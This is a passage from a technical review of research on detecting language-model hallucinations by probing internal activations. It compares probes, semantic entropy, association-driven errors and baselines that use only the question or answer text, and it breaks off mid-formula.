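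This is good evidence that the direction affects the model's verdicts, but weaker evidence that it represents truth. A difference-of-means direction trained only to separate likely from unlikely text, on data that contained no true or false statements, moved the smaller model's verdicts by 70%. In these translations, likely statements are nearly always true.

Other datasets separate truth from probability. After "The city of Paris is not in", the most probable country is France, which makes the statement false. On negated statements about cities, truth and probability had a correlation of −0.63 in the 70-billion-parameter model. Probes trained on likely and unlikely text did worse than chance on datasets like this. But probes trained only on comparisons such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" and their opposites labelled more than 95% of the Spanish translations correctly in both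 the 13- and 70-billion-parameter models. This was true of logistic regression, difference of means, and a method by Burns and colleagues that needs no truth labels. The models therefore seem to represent truth, or something close to it, along a direction separate from probability, at least for short statements that they almost certainly have enough information to classify.

### Which layer and which token

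Most combinations of layer and token are poor places to look for a truth signal. Marks and Tegmark narrowed the search with an experiment called patching. They gave the 13-billion-parameter model the false statement "The city of Chicago is in Canada", then the same statement with Toronto in place of Chicago, which makes it true. They copied one activation at a time from the Toronto run into the Chicago run and recorded how far each copy shifted the model's verdict towards TRUE.

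Three groups of activations made a difference: those on the name of the city, those on the last word of the statement and the full stop after it, and those on the final token, just before the model wrote its verdict. At the second group, the model has processed the whole statement but has not yet started computing its answer. Marks and Tegmark built their probes from this group, using the full stop at layer 15. The largest model showed the three-group pattern for cities but not for translations.

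Most researchers skip the patching and try many layers, then keep the one that scores best on validation examples, which are labelled cases set aside for this choice. The best layer is usually somewhere past the middle. Azaria and Mitchell got their best results at layer 16 for Llama 2 and layer 20 for OPT. In Mrykhin and Malykh (2026), *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*, the best layers of three Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, were typically 7 to 11 layers before the end. A common explanation is that early layers mostly process individual words, while the last ones mostly predict the next token. The best layer for one dataset may not be the best for a probe that will be used on another.

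The choice of token matters more for long answers. Suppose a model writes "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city" and continues for two more sentences. The last token may have little to do with Hartford. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, therefore probed the "exact answer tokens", the tokens that, if changed, would make a right answer wrong or a wrong answer right. They used a language model to find these tokens.

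They tested four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on ten datasets. These are the AUROCs for the two models that had post-training, on trivia questions and on maths problems:

| Signal | Mistral 7B, trivia | Llama 3 8B, trivia | Mistral 7B, maths | Llama 3 8B, maths |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lowest token score within the exact answer | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| Probe at the end of the question | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
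| Probe at the last token of the answer | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.82 |
| Probe at the exact answer | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.95 |

Probing at the exact answer worked best in every column, though for Llama 3 on trivia it scored only 0.02 higher than probing at the last token. Restricting attention to the exact answer also helped a simple signal from the model's output, the lowest token score. For Mistral on trivia, detection with this signal improved from 0.63 to 0.75 when Orgad and colleagues used only the exact answer instead of the whole response. Some of the apparent advantage of probes in older comparisons may therefore come from measuring uncertainty over the wrong tokens.

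### Statements read, answers written and answers still to come

Azaria and Mitchell measured the 83% accuracy on statements that the model read but did not write. To detect confabulations, a probe has to classify what the model writes, and they tested this too. They gave OPT a true statement, let it write the next sentence, and had three people fact-check the 245 resulting factual sentences. The probes, still trained on the template statements, got only 56% to 64% right, depending on the layer. The probes labelled about 70% of the sentences true. Moving the cut-off raised the accuracy to between 65% and 71%. The best layer also changed, from the 20th to the 28th, and Azaria and Mitchell had no good explanation for this.

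Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025), in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, closely reproduced these results and then made the task more realistic. They objected that many of the false statements were absurd, such as one saying that zebras fly, so they chose false statements to which the model gave a fairly high probability. The probes still worked reasonably well, with an average accuracy of 74% to 77% at Llama 2's best layer.

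Servedio and colleagues found that truthfulness probes performed poorly on language models' own answers. They had Llama 2 and OPT answer trivia questions and trained new probes on those answers. Even with training data that matched the task, the probes' average accuracy was only 55% to 59%, depending on the model and layer.

That result differs from the 0.83 to 0.85 that Orgad and colleagues report for trivia. The studies used different models and different measures (accuracy and AUROC), but the choice of questions probably explains more of the gap. Servedio and colleagues asked every question ten times and kept only those that the model got right about half the time. Each remaining question had both right and wrong answers, so a probe gained nothing by recognizing hard questions. Orgad and colleagues also kept questions that were very easy or very hard for the model, and their probe reached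 0.76 for Mistral before the model began its answer. The two groups' probes also read different tokens. A score for written answers is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the researchers selected the questions.

Results vary widely even within one study. Mrykhin and Malykh trained linear probes on the Qwen3 models' own answers and got AUROCs from 0.51 to 0.82. Both extremes came from the smallest model, the lowest on medical exam questions and the highest on school mathematics.

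A probe can also run before the model answers. In *LLM Internal States Reveal Hallucination Risk Faced With a Query*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a small neural network to predict whether Llama 2 7B would respond badly, using the activation of the last token of the user's request. Across 15 kinds of task, from translation to summarizing, the network was right 84% of the time on average. Asking the model whether it could respond accurately was nearly useless, because it almost always answered yes. The 84% figure is somewhat inflated, because Ji and colleagues labelled a response good or bad only when three automatic measures agreed, which leaves out the borderline cases.

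If a model sometimes answers KRAS G12C and sometimes G12D to the same question, the activation before the answer is identical in both cases, so no probe at that point can distinguish the right answer from the wrong one. The probe can still estimate how likely the model is to answer the question wrongly, which is useful for deciding whether to look something up first.

### Kinds of error and kinds of task

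Orgad and colleagues also asked whether a probe could recognize what kind of mistake a model tends to make on a question. They sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and sorted the questions by the pattern of answers. Then they trained probes to recognize each pattern from the model's activations for a single answer.

The probes recognized the pattern with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.90 when the model gave more than ten different answers, but only 0.59 to 0.67 when it gave the same wrong answer at least half the time. These figures measure how well a probe identifies the pattern, not how well it separates right answers from wrong ones. Repeated wrong answers are among the hardest patterns for the probes to recognize, which is a little discouraging because they are also the hardest to spot from the output.

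Orgad and colleagues got a more encouraging result in another experiment, where they used their error-detecting probe to pick the best of the 30 answers. In some cases, this raised accuracy by 30 to 40 percentage points on questions the model usually got wrong but occasionally got right. The activations evidently contained information about the right answer that the model's usual answers did not reflect.

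Finally, they trained a probe on each of their ten datasets and tested it on the other nine. Most AUROCs were above 0.5, but this is weak evidence of a general truth signal because the lowest token score within the exact answer did about as well without any training. The probes clearly beat it only between tasks that need similar skills, such as trivia and questions about film roles, or different tests of common sense. The measure also counted a reversed ranking as a success, so an AUROC of 0.3 became 0.7. Orgad and colleagues conclude that models have several skill-specific signals of truthfulness instead of a universal one. Marks and Tegmark's more hopeful result came from much simpler statements that the models only read.

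### Training on consistency instead of truth

Labeling answers as true or false takes a lot of work, and automatic labels are often wrong. In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) avoid truth labels by training a probe to predict semantic entropy. They compute the entropy from ten sampled answers to each training question and split the questions into a high and a low group. They then train a logistic regression to predict the group from one activation. The trained probe needs only one answer, or none if it uses an activation from the end of the question, so it avoids nearly all of the computation that repeated sampling requires.

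The experiments covered four sets of questions and five models, ranging from Phi-3 Mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, to the 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3. For short answers, the probes predicted high or low entropy with AUROCs between 0.7 and 0.95. Probes that read only the question did slightly worse. One of the highest scores, on the biomedical set, was partly an artefact. That set contains many yes-or-no questions, which leave little room for answers with different meanings, so a probe can score well just by recognizing them.

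Kossen and colleagues also tested whether the probe responds to what the model can answer. When they added a passage containing the answer to each trivia question, Llama 2 7B's accuracy rose from 26% to 78% and its average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's predictions also fell, although the probe had never been trained on questions with passages.

When the test questions resembled the training ones, these probes detected wrong answers about as well as probes trained on correctness. On tasks absent from training, they did better by an average of 0.02 to 0.11 in AUROC, depending on the model. Kossen and colleagues suggest that uncertainty is easier to read from a model's activations than correctness because uncertainty is a property of the model, while correctness also depends on the outside world. The probes still did worse than sampling ten answers. They also share the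 main weakness of semantic entropy, which is that even a perfect probe of this kind would miss a wrong answer that the model repeats every time.

### How much of the signal is one shift

In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, Lee, Seo and Lim (2026) tested whether elaborate probes detect hallucinations better than simple ones. They had three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters read paired factual and hallucinated responses from three datasets. Well-regularized logistic regression reached an average AUROC of 0.952 at each model's best layer, and none of the twelve more complicated designs they built did better. Adding a layer of non-linear units to the probe changed the result by at most 0.002.

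They argue that a single shift in the mean, the θ of difference of means, dominates the signal. These are the average scores behind that claim:

| Probe | AUROC |
| --- | --- |
| Difference of means alone | 0.834 |
| Difference of means, corrected for covariance | 0.920 |
| Logistic regression with strong regularization | 0.952 |
| Logistic regression after removing the mean direction | 0.499 |

The last row adds very little, because the result would be the same for any dataset, however its signal was arranged. Marks and Tegmark cite a theorem that when two classes have the same average, no linear probe can beat a constant guess. In the four-point example, deleting the first number from each activation leaves 2, 2, −2 and −2, which no longer distinguish the true statements from the false ones.

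The other, more informative rows show that the shift alone accounts for about three quarters of what logistic regression achieves above chance (0.334/0.452 = 0.74). Most of the remainder comes from correcting for features that vary along with truth, as in the example, which doesn't require a more complex kind of probe. "Nearly all the signal" is therefore fair only if it includes that correction. Anyone proposing an elaborate probe should first compare it with properly regularized logistic regression.

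It is less clear whether simple probes are also enough for a model's own answers. Mrykhin and Malykh improved on logistic regression in eight of nine tests by adding a few trainable vectors to the model's input. For the largest Qwen3 model on trivia, the AUROC rose from 0.755 to 0.868. But they regularized their logistic regression much more weakly than Lee and colleagues did, which may explain part of the gap. In a separate comparison on chat versions of their models, Lee and colleagues raised logistic regression's AUROC from 0.935 to 0.957 just by regularizing it more strongly.

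A probe's score seems to depend far more on whether the examples are paired than on the model's size. In a further run on 25 models, scores for paired examples were roughly 0.86 to 0.91 for models below 2 billion parameters and nearly 0.98 for a 70-billion-parameter Llama. In a small trial with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, Lee and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.943 on paired examples from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. When they applied the mean direction from those pairs to answers the model had written itself, the AUROC fell to 0.477. That direction was almost at right angles to the one that separated the model's own right and wrong answers.

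## Which confabulations leave an internal trace

Probes catch some of a model's false answers and miss others, and an overall AUROC doesn't show which. One likely reason is that models reach wrong answers in different ways. When a name hardly appears in the training text, the model has to guess, and the guess leaves a fairly clear trace in the activations. Errors about common names often don't leave a clear trace, because the model may produce them through the same steps that usually produce a right answer.

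### How a model recalls a fact

In each layer, two operations update a token's hidden activation. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, using weights that set how much each of them contributes. A small network called an MLP then processes each token separately. The layer adds both results to the activation it received:

xᵢ(new) = xᵢ(old) + aᵢ + mᵢ

where aᵢ comes from attention and mᵢ from the MLP. Only attention moves information between tokens, so blocking it at chosen places reveals which information the model needs to move, and when.

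Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, applied this technique to GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, and GPT-J, with 6 billion. For each model they took about 1,200 prompts that it completed correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by", followed by "Apple". They stopped the last token from receiving anything from the subject ("Beats Music") across several neighbouring layers, and measured how far the probability of the right answer fell. They did the same for the words that express the relation. Recall turned out to have three steps:

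1. The early layers enrich the subject. They add related facts to the activation at the subject's last token. For "Iron Man", the words that this activation most favoured included Marvel, Ultron, Tony and Stark. In the upper layers, close to half of the 50 most favoured tokens were typically ones that appear in Wikipedia passages about the subject. Switching off ten consecutive early MLPs in GPT-2 cut that share by about 88%.
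2. The last token receives the relation and then the subject. Blocking the relation lowered the probability of the right answer by 35% to 45%. Blocking the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered it by up to 60%.
3. Attention in the upper layers extracts the answer. For 68% of GPT-2's prompts, the final answer was already the top word in at least one attention update to the last token. In the subject's own activation, it ranked only about 1,000th on average, so attention was selecting it from a large number of associated words.

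*Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirms the role of early MLPs in GPT-style models but finds that Qwen models store facts more in their attention layers. Geva and colleagues studied only correct answers, so their work does not show what happens inside a model when it gets a fact wrong.

### Familiar and unfamiliar names

Some models have internal features that distinguish names they can recall facts about from names they can't. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) found these features with sparse autoencoders, which are networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Many of these directions, or features, respond to something a person can recognize.

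The researchers asked two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, about basketball players, films, cities and songs. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They discarded the rest. They then scored each feature by

s = (share of known entities that activate it) − (share of unknown entities that activate it)

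A feature that responded to 90% of known players and 10% of unknown ones would score 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.80. To avoid features that work only for players, they compared features by their lowest score across the four entity types. They found features that respond to unknown entities by reversing the subtraction. The best features were in the middle layers. One responded to "Michael Jordan" and "Yellow Submarine", and another to "Michael Joordan" and "Turquoise Submarine".

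These features influence whether a chat model declines to answer. On 100 questions about unknown entities, the smaller Gemma model refused some of the time without intervention, and almost every time when the researchers added the "unknown" direction to its activations. When they removed that direction from the model's parameters, refusals fell sharply. Adding the "known" direction made the model invent facts about Wilson Brown, a non-existent player it would otherwise have declined to discuss. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B. The intervention was also rather heavy, since the added vectors were about twice as long as the activations.

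The features also appear to affect the last step of recall. The attention units that extract facts attend more strongly to known names than to unknown ones. Adding the "unknown" direction weakened that attention even for famous names.

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic, has a similar mechanism. Features that promote a refusal are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. This mechanism can fail when the name is familiar but the requested fact isn't available. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", which he didn't write. His name had weakly activated some of the familiar-name features, and suppressing those features made the model refuse. When asked about a lesser-known researcher, the model answered that it couldn't name a paper.

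A familiarity feature therefore can't show that an answer is correct. Ferrando and colleagues also looked for features that separate right answers from wrong ones, excluding refusals. In an earlier Gemma chat model, the best feature they found had an AUROC of 0.73 when read just before the answer. In ordinary text, it activates on passages about undisclosed information, such as a report that the cause of a fire is still under investigation.

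### Errors that follow the recall route

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that activations mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something, not whether the result is true. For example, Barack Obama's name often appears near "Chicago" in training text. A model could use that association to complete "Barack Obama studied in the city of" with "Chicago", which they count as correct, or to claim falsely that he was born there. Obama taught in Chicago but studied elsewhere, so "taught" would make a better example. By contrast, a model that completes "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of" with "Portland" may have no stored information about her.

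The data don't include birthplaces. The researchers asked two open-weight models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, for people's fathers, mothers, spouses and dates of birth, because such answers are easy to check. They then blocked attention from the subject and measured how much the probabilities of the next token changed. Their measure was the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

JS(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log(Q/M), with M = (P + Q)/2

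where P and Q are the probabilities before and after blocking. It is 0 if blocking changes nothing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model chooses between two names with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and that blocking the subject makes them 0.5 each. The divergence is then about 0.10. If the probabilities had been 0.6 and 0.4 to begin with, it would be only 0.005.

The cut-off was the average divergence for correct answers. Wrong answers above it counted as association-driven, and the other wrong answers as unassociated. Of Llama's 12,293 answers, 3,506 were correct, 1,406 were association-driven errors and 7,381 were unassociated errors.

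Cheang and colleagues then tested how well five signals separate each group of errors from correct answers. These are the AUROCs for Llama:

| Signal | Unassociated errors | Association-driven errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probe on the subject's last token | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Probe on attention from the last token to the subject | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Probe on the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Token probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
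| Popularity of the subject | 0.87 | 0.48 |

Mistral's results had the same pattern, and its best probe reached only 0.63 on association-driven errors. Checking whether five sampled answers from Llama agreed in meaning also worked less well on these errors, with an AUROC of 0.62 compared with 0.84 on unassociated errors.

An overall score can hide this weakness. Association-driven errors make up 16% of Llama's errors, so token probability would still have a decent AUROC on the full mix, about 0.84 × 0.86 + 0.16 × 0.49 = 0.80, despite doing no better than guessing on the association-driven errors.

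Association-driven errors make up a larger share of errors about well-known people. The researchers divided the subjects into three groups by Wikipedia page views, a rough measure of how often a person appears in training text. For the least popular group, 5% of Llama's answers were correct, 1% were association-driven errors and 94% were unassociated errors. For the most popular group, the figures were 52%, 14% and 34%. Association-driven errors therefore rose from about 1% of errors in the least popular group to 29% in the most popular. If people mostly ask chatbots about well-known subjects, detectors will perform worse in practice than in tests full of obscure names.

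The activations show why the two groups differ. By layer 25 of Llama's 32, the last-token activations for different correct answers are quite dissimilar, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.2 (identical directions would give 1). The same is true of association-driven errors. Activations for unassociated errors are more alike, at about 0.5, presumably because little information about the person has reached them, so they mostly reflect the prompt's shared wording.

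This also affects attempts to train a model to say that it doesn't know. The researchers trained one copy of Llama to refuse on 1,000 unassociated errors and another to refuse on 1,000 association-driven errors. They also trained each copy to keep giving 1,000 correct answers. On new questions of the type it had been trained to refuse, the first copy refused 82% of the time and the second only 33%. The first copy refused on 28% of association-driven errors, but it also refused on 29.5% of the questions that Llama had originally answered correctly, so it hadn't learned to tell those two groups apart.

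### How much of the result comes from the labels

Cheang and colleagues sorted the errors by how much they depend on attention to the subject, so the labels guarantee that this attention will matter more for one group than for the other. They acknowledge this problem and point to two other interventions, in which they corrupted the activations of the subject's tokens and, separately, those of the last token. Both interventions affected association-driven errors much as they affected correct answers, but changed unassociated errors considerably less.

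This reply is only partly convincing. Information about the subject can reach the last token only through attention, so corrupting the subject's tokens largely repeats the test that produced the labels. The intervention on the last token is more independent of that test.

The detection results are better evidence for the claim. The labelling does not prevent a probe from separating association-driven errors from correct answers, because the two groups could still differ in some other part of the activation. Yet probes trained on labelled examples of both separated them poorly. Their best score was 0.69, well above the 0.49 for token probability, so there is some internal trace, but it is too weak to rely on.

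The labels probably exaggerate the contrast between unassociated errors and correct answers. All unassociated errors fall below the cut-off for dependence on the subject, while correct answers fall on both sides of it. A detector can therefore score well just by measuring how strongly an answer depends on the subject. A fairer test would compare unassociated errors with correct answers that depend on the subject just as weakly. The label "association-driven" is also somewhat loose, because a model could guess a father's name by reusing the child's surname. That answer would depend on the subject even if the model had learned nothing about the family.

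### Two routes to a truth signal

Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) give a more optimistic account in *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, in which probes draw on two sources of evidence. They trained probes to detect wrong answers in 12 open-weight models of 1 to 70 billion parameters, using four sets of questions. They blocked attention from the key words of each question, such as "capital" and "South Carolina", and checked whether the probe's prediction changed. They called the case question-anchored if it did and answer-anchored if it didn't.

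Two further experiments supported the division. In one, the researchers replaced the subject of each correctly answered question with a subject from another question. This flipped the probe's output much more often in question-anchored cases than in answer-anchored ones. In the other, they gave the model its answer without any question. The probe's output barely changed in answer-anchored cases, so the information behind it must have come from the answer itself.

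Question-anchored cases tended to involve popular entities and had a higher share of correct answers. This fits the recall account, in which information about a well-known subject flows from the question to the answer. But the difference in accuracy may partly result from how the cases were classified. If blocking the question tends to push the probe towards "false", most verdicts that flip will have started as "true", and most of those answers will be correct.

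The distinction improves detection. A second probe could usually identify the route from the unaltered activations, with AUROCs from 0.75 to 0.93 for three models. Luo and colleagues used it to weight the outputs of two specialized probes. For Llama 3 8B, this raised the AUROC from 0.89 to 0.92 on PopQA, whose questions cover famous and obscure entities, and from 0.70 to 0.75 on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. An alternative method, adjusting the attention between answer and question, raised the AUROC to 0.94 and 0.79 respectively.

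None of this shows that a probe can catch association-driven errors, because the scores cover all errors together. The whole improvement could come from better detection of guesses about obscure entities. Association-driven errors are probably most common among the question-anchored cases, since both tend to involve popular subjects. If the probe relies on a strong flow of information from the subject in those cases, these are the errors that should mislead it.

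### Confident errors in financial questions

*Confidently Wrong* (Wang, 2026) tested whether a probe can catch wrong answers that a model repeats every time, which semantic entropy misses. Three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters read excerpts from company filings and calculated a figure, such as a growth rate or a share of a total. Wang then had each model answer eight more times, and called the first answer confident if all eight agreed with it.

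On FinQA, the larger of two sets of questions, 15% to 23% of the confident answers were wrong, depending on the model. A logistic-regression probe, which read the average activation over the answer at two-thirds of the model's depth, detected these errors better than any single output-side signal in the comparison:

| Model | Best output-side signal | Probe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.62 | 0.77 |
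| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.62 | 0.76 |

The output-side signals were token probabilities and the model's judgment of whether its answer was true. The probe's lead was less certain on the smaller set of questions, because each model gave only 44 to 74 confident wrong answers there.

Comparing the probe's AUROC with a baseline of 0.5 makes the probe look better than it is. In a pilot, Wang trained the same kind of probe on a copy of Qwen3 8B with random parameters, which had learned nothing. That probe reached about 0.63 using surface features of the text. Compared with 0.63, 0.70 is a modest improvement and 0.77 a more substantial one.

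The study shows that an error can be perfectly repeatable and still leave an internal trace. These aren't errors of recall, though, because the filing contains the numbers. The models usually applied the wrong operation, chose the wrong figures or reversed a sign. The probe had its largest advantage on errors of calculation and sign, with AUROCs of 0.70 to 0.81, while a trained combination of the output-side signals reached only 0.47 to 0.61. A growth rate with the wrong sign has little in common with a false birthplace that the model associates with a famous name. Wang doesn't test such association-driven errors of recall, so the study provides no evidence that a probe can catch them.

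### Taking away the misleading clue

Another way to look for these errors is to change the question and see how the answer changes. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (Tong, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model must choose between Eric Clapton and Rod Stewart. The question describes a musician associated with Warner Bros. Records but not with an act called the All-Stars. Both men fit the first clue, but only Stewart fits the second. The model picks Clapton, perhaps because its training text links him more closely with the label.

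The researchers tested this explanation by training three models further on facts about 50 pairs of invented people. When a fact was true of both people in a pair but appeared more often in the training text with one of them, the models came to favour that person in their answers. The effect was much larger in one model than in another.

Strong associations alone don't identify errors, however. On questions about scientists, the researchers neutralized a key phrase, such as the name of an award, and measured how much the model's preference between the two candidates changed. The average change was 0.45 for wrong answers and 0.50 for right ones. Cheang and colleagues likewise found that correct answers and association-driven errors rely on the subject to a similar degree.

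Removing the influential phrase after a wrong answer often lets the model recover the right one, whereas removing it after a right answer tends to leave the model undecided between the right and wrong answers. Tong and colleagues built a detector on this difference. It reached an AUROC of 0.91 on questions about scientists for which the models could recall the necessary facts.

This is the best evidence so far that some association-driven errors can be caught, but the detector works by changing the input and checking the response, not by reading hidden activations. It needs a rival answer for comparison and extra runs of the model for every question. A false birthplace for Obama might be harder to catch this way, because the misleading clue is his name, and the question can't be asked without it.

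## Whether a probe reads the model or only the question and the text

The Oxford engineers could trust their hardware test because it tracked a property that the flow rate hardly affected. A language model has no internal quantity that is similarly independent of its input, because it computes every activation from the input text. Its activations therefore reflect the topic, the difficulty of the question and the wording of the answer, along with anything the model has computed about whether the answer is true. A probe that picks up only topic, difficulty or wording can still get a high AUROC. To test whether a probe picks up more than these, researchers compare it with methods that don't use the model's activations.

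### When the wording gives the answer away

Some datasets make things very easy for such a rival. Hussain and Kantarcioglu tested their 22 detectors on six datasets, and in four of these the prompt contains both a correct and a hallucinated answer. As a control, they measured how similar the answers are in wording, using word counts that give more weight to rare words. This reached an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval, whose answer pairs came from ChatGPT. Here are some of the results for Llama 3.3 70B, the one model on which they ran every method:

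| Detector | HaluEval | TruthfulQA | HaluBench | RAGTruth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Text similarity | 0.98 | 0.69 | 0.77 | – |
| Azaria and Mitchell's kind of probe | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.91 | 0.46 |
| DRIFT, a probe on differences between layers | 0.96 | 0.73 | 0.91 | 0.47 |
| Variation of activations over ten samples | 0.69 | 0.27 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| Mean log-probability | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.52 |

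The text measure is a flawed control because its formula includes the reference answer, which someone checking a chatbot doesn't have. The 0.98 therefore doesn't prove that a reader without the answer key could spot the false answers that easily. Hussain and Kantarcioglu got better evidence by having the model write its own answers to the HaluEval questions. DRIFT's AUROC fell from 0.96 to 0.62, so about three quarters of its advantage over guessing had come from the way the dataset presents the answers.

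The two supervised probes reached AUROCs of about 0.91 on HaluBench for the Llama model and averaged 0.88 across twelve models of 3.8 to 72 billion parameters. Hussain and Kantarcioglu treat this as a real internal signal because HaluBench doesn't put a labelled pair of answers in the prompt. But text similarity reached 0.77 on the same benchmark, so the probes beat it by about 0.14, compared with 0.41 over chance.

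It also matters who wrote the answers, because a self-diagnostic has to come from the model that made the statement. Hussain and Kantarcioglu describe HaluBench and RAGTruth as datasets in which the model answers freely. Yet each dataset has a single set of labels for all twelve models, with exactly 250 true and 250 false answers on HaluBench. If the models had written their own answers, they would have made different mistakes, and each model would need its own labels. *Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026) lists the six models that wrote RAGTruth's answers, all from 2023, and none of them is among the twelve. The twelve models probably didn't write HaluBench's answers either. If so, the 0.91 measures how well a model's activations separate true from false text that it reads, and is little evidence of whether they would reveal its own errors.

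Hussain and Kantarcioglu summarize their RAGTruth results by saying that every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57, but their detailed results include a 0.78, shown in the table, and a 0.39 for another detector. Other researchers have got much better results on RAGTruth with more training data, so it would be wrong to conclude that activations carry no signal there.

The visible text can be enough even when the model writes its own answers. According to *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026), a baseline that uses ten features of the answer text matches or beats probes in ordinary generation. Labels that come from a rule of thumb can also mislead, according to the same paper. If a grading program marks an answer wrong whenever it lacks the exact reference phrase, a probe can score well by recognizing unusual phrasing, and it will keep scoring well on new datasets graded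 by the same program.

### Recognizing hard questions

A probe that runs before the model answers can still use the question, though not the wording of the answer. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (2025) distinguishes self-awareness, which depends on the state of the model, from "question-awareness", which doesn't. It criticizes the SelfAware dataset for testing only question-awareness. Each question in SelfAware is labeled answerable or unanswerable, and the label is the same for every model. A question about what the model likes to do, for example, is unanswerable for all of them, so a detector can classify it correctly from the question alone.

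Features of the question alone can be strong clues to whether a model's answer is wrong. In Cheang and colleagues' experiment, the Wikipedia popularity of the person in the question separated Llama's unassociated errors from its correct answers almost as well as the probes did.

Kazei built a benchmark, ConfabQA, to measure how much activations add to the information in the question. Its 784 questions cover science, history, culture and cinema. Some concern well-known facts from before the models' training data ended, some concern obscure facts from the same period, and the rest concern later events. Without the obscure questions, the set would contain only easy old questions and impossible new ones, and a probe could succeed by detecting whether a question is about something recent, which requires no insight into the model. A probe on Qwen3 1.7B separated old from new questions with 98.2%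 accuracy, but a classifier given only the text reached 95.2%, largely because nearly every new question names a year.

Kazei trained each probe on the activation at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything, and compared its accuracy with that of the best of four classifiers that used only the question or information about it. The simplest classifier used word counts, and the one with the most information also had the subject area and expected difficulty. In predicting whether Qwen's answer would be correct, the probe beat the best classifier by 2.4 percentage points on all the questions and by 3.0 on the older ones, but trailed it by 2.5 on the obscure ones. These differences mean little, because accuracy varied by 3 to 6 points between parts of the test data.

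Other combinations of model and task gave larger margins (in percentage points):

| What the probe predicts | Qwen3 1.7B | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.2 3B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refusal or confabulation, ConfabQA | 7.4 | 16.3 | 2.2 |
| Correct or not, PopQA | 4.4 | – | 24.9 |
| Correct or not, TriviaQA | 9.6 | – | 21.3 |

Llama's correctness margins on PopQA and TriviaQA are strong evidence that its activations contain information about whether it answers correctly that these question-only classifiers can't recover. Refusals don't fully explain the margins, since 20.8 and 17.7 points remained after Kazei dropped the refusals. Model size doesn't explain why Llama's margins were larger, because Qwen3 4B is larger than this Llama model but had a margin of only 5.8 points on PopQA. Kazei suspects a difference in post-training. Meta's account of Llama 3 describes a stage that trained the model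 to refuse questions it had answered confidently and wrongly, and the reports on Qwen3 and Gemma describe nothing similar. His experiments can't separate the effect of that stage from the effects of other differences between the model families. On ConfabQA, Llama's correctness margins were 11 to 12 points for the older and the obscure questions, but the uncertainty ranges included zero.

In Qwen and Gemma, the activations distinguish upcoming refusals from upcoming confabulations more clearly than they distinguish right answers from wrong ones. But the activations are read just before the model writes its first word, and nearly all of Qwen's refusals open with "As of my knowledge cutoff". When Kazei converted the probe's direction into token scores, the ten highest-scoring tokens were all versions of "as". The probe is therefore largely detecting an opening that the model is about to produce.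 This is a real internal signal, but it is less useful than one that separates confabulations from correct answers, because a user can already tell a refusal from a confabulation by reading it.

Token probabilities didn't provide that distinction. Qwen's correct answers had a typical token probability of about 0.90 and its other answers about 0.86, with heavy overlap. The five most confident confabulations had token probabilities of about 0.95. In a trial of sports questions that Kazei later dropped, Qwen assigned about 0.92 per token to the false claim that Alexander Zverev had beaten Novak Djokovic in the 2023 French Open final, which Djokovic won.

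Comparing two answers to the same question rules out question difficulty as an explanation for a probe's success. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) made this comparison with a 2.6-billion-parameter model that runs its layers four times for each token. The model solved logic puzzles, and the probe used activations from the first 48 tokens of its reasoning, in cases where the model had not yet stated an answer. The probe predicted whether the final answer would be right with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for token probabilities.

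Much of that could reflect how difficult the puzzles are. On a further 1,164 puzzles, token probabilities combined with simple features of the question predicted success about as well as the probe. But when Kirin paired a right and a wrong answer to the same puzzle, the probe scored the right one higher 74% of the time. Puzzle difficulty can't explain that difference, because both answers were to the same puzzle. However, there were only 73 pairs, and the same test on school mathematics was inconclusive because the model was right about 95% of the time.

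Kirin needed to be careful about stated answers. In an earlier test, he had cut each text just before the final-answer line, but a later audit of 1,557 answers found that 56% had already stated the correct conclusion by that point. A probe on that text may be checking an answer already in the text instead of predicting one.

### Adding activations to everything else

Beating one rival doesn't show that a probe is worth having, since several weak output-side signals might together do the same job. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, therefore combined the output-side information into one baseline. It used the prompt, the answer, its format, token probabilities, and the agreement between repeated samples. They then added the score of a probe and measured

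gain = AUROC(output side + activations) − AUROC(output side)
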